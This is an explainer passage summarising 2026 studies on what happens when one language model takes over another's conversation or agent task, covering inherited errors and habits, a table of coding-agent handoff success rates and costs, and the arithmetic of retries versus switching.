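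### What the new model takes over from the old one

A wrong draft in the context can mislead a model even when another model wrote it, so switching models but keeping the context may leave some of the problem in place. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which a different model wrote. They tried all pairings of nine models.

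Most switches had no clear effect. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5-nano gained the most, 13 points, when it continued from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the most, 8 points, when it continued from GPT-5-nano. On questions about a passage, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own. The passage was still in the context, but Khraishi and colleagues think the new model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of checking them against the passage.

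A model that takes over a task can pick up the previous model's habits as well as its errors. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Choi, Hwang and colleagues switched models between the parts of longer shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the 4B version, but after inheriting the 4B model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. Stronger models generally scored lower when they continued from a weaker model's history than from their own. The drop was smaller but remained when the two histories contained the same successes and failures, so wrong answers alone didn't cause it.

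Giving the 27B model a summary of the 4B model's history instead of the full history raised its average score from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below its score with its own history. But giving the 4B model a summary of the 27B model's history instead of the full history lowered its score from 28.6% to 14.7%.

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured the effect on coding agents, including the cost. A weaker model started each SWE-bench Verified issue and a stronger one took over at a preset step. They compared only runs that lasted long enough to reach the switch:

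| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Switch, full history kept | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch, with a summary by the weaker model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Switch, history removed but files kept | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Abandon the attempt and restart with the stronger model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
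| Stronger model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

The stronger models recovered less than half of their advantage when given the full history. For the Claude pair, abandoning the weaker model's work and starting again was cheaper and more successful. Removing only the history helped, but the edited files still seemed to limit the stronger models. The switches happened at fixed points, whether or not the weaker model was in trouble, so the results may differ for runs that are clearly stuck.

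The old context is more useful when it contains information the new model would otherwise have to find. On web-research questions, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 96% of its advantage when given the full history, though this cost more than restarting. When a weaker coding model took over from a stronger one, removing the history lowered the share of issues solved from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT pair.

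### Switching or retrying for the same money

Ganz and colleagues didn't give the weaker models a second attempt. One run of GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much as eight runs of Luna, and the difference in their averages implies that Sol solves at least 60% of Luna's failures. Eight retries of Luna would therefore have to solve at least 60% of those failures to match switching to Sol for about the same money.

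Eight more attempts by Luna might match that. Under the Beta model of success rates, they would solve about 69% of Luna's failures if the pooled correlation between attempts is 0.5, and 58% if it is 0.6. Switching looks better for the Claude pair. One Opus run cost less than two Haiku runs and must have solved at least 47% of Haiku's failures, while two more Haiku attempts would solve only about 44% at a correlation of 0.5.

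These estimates assume a verifier that can identify a correct fix. Without one, the user would have to choose from up to nine Luna attempts, so a single answer from the stronger model is usually better value.
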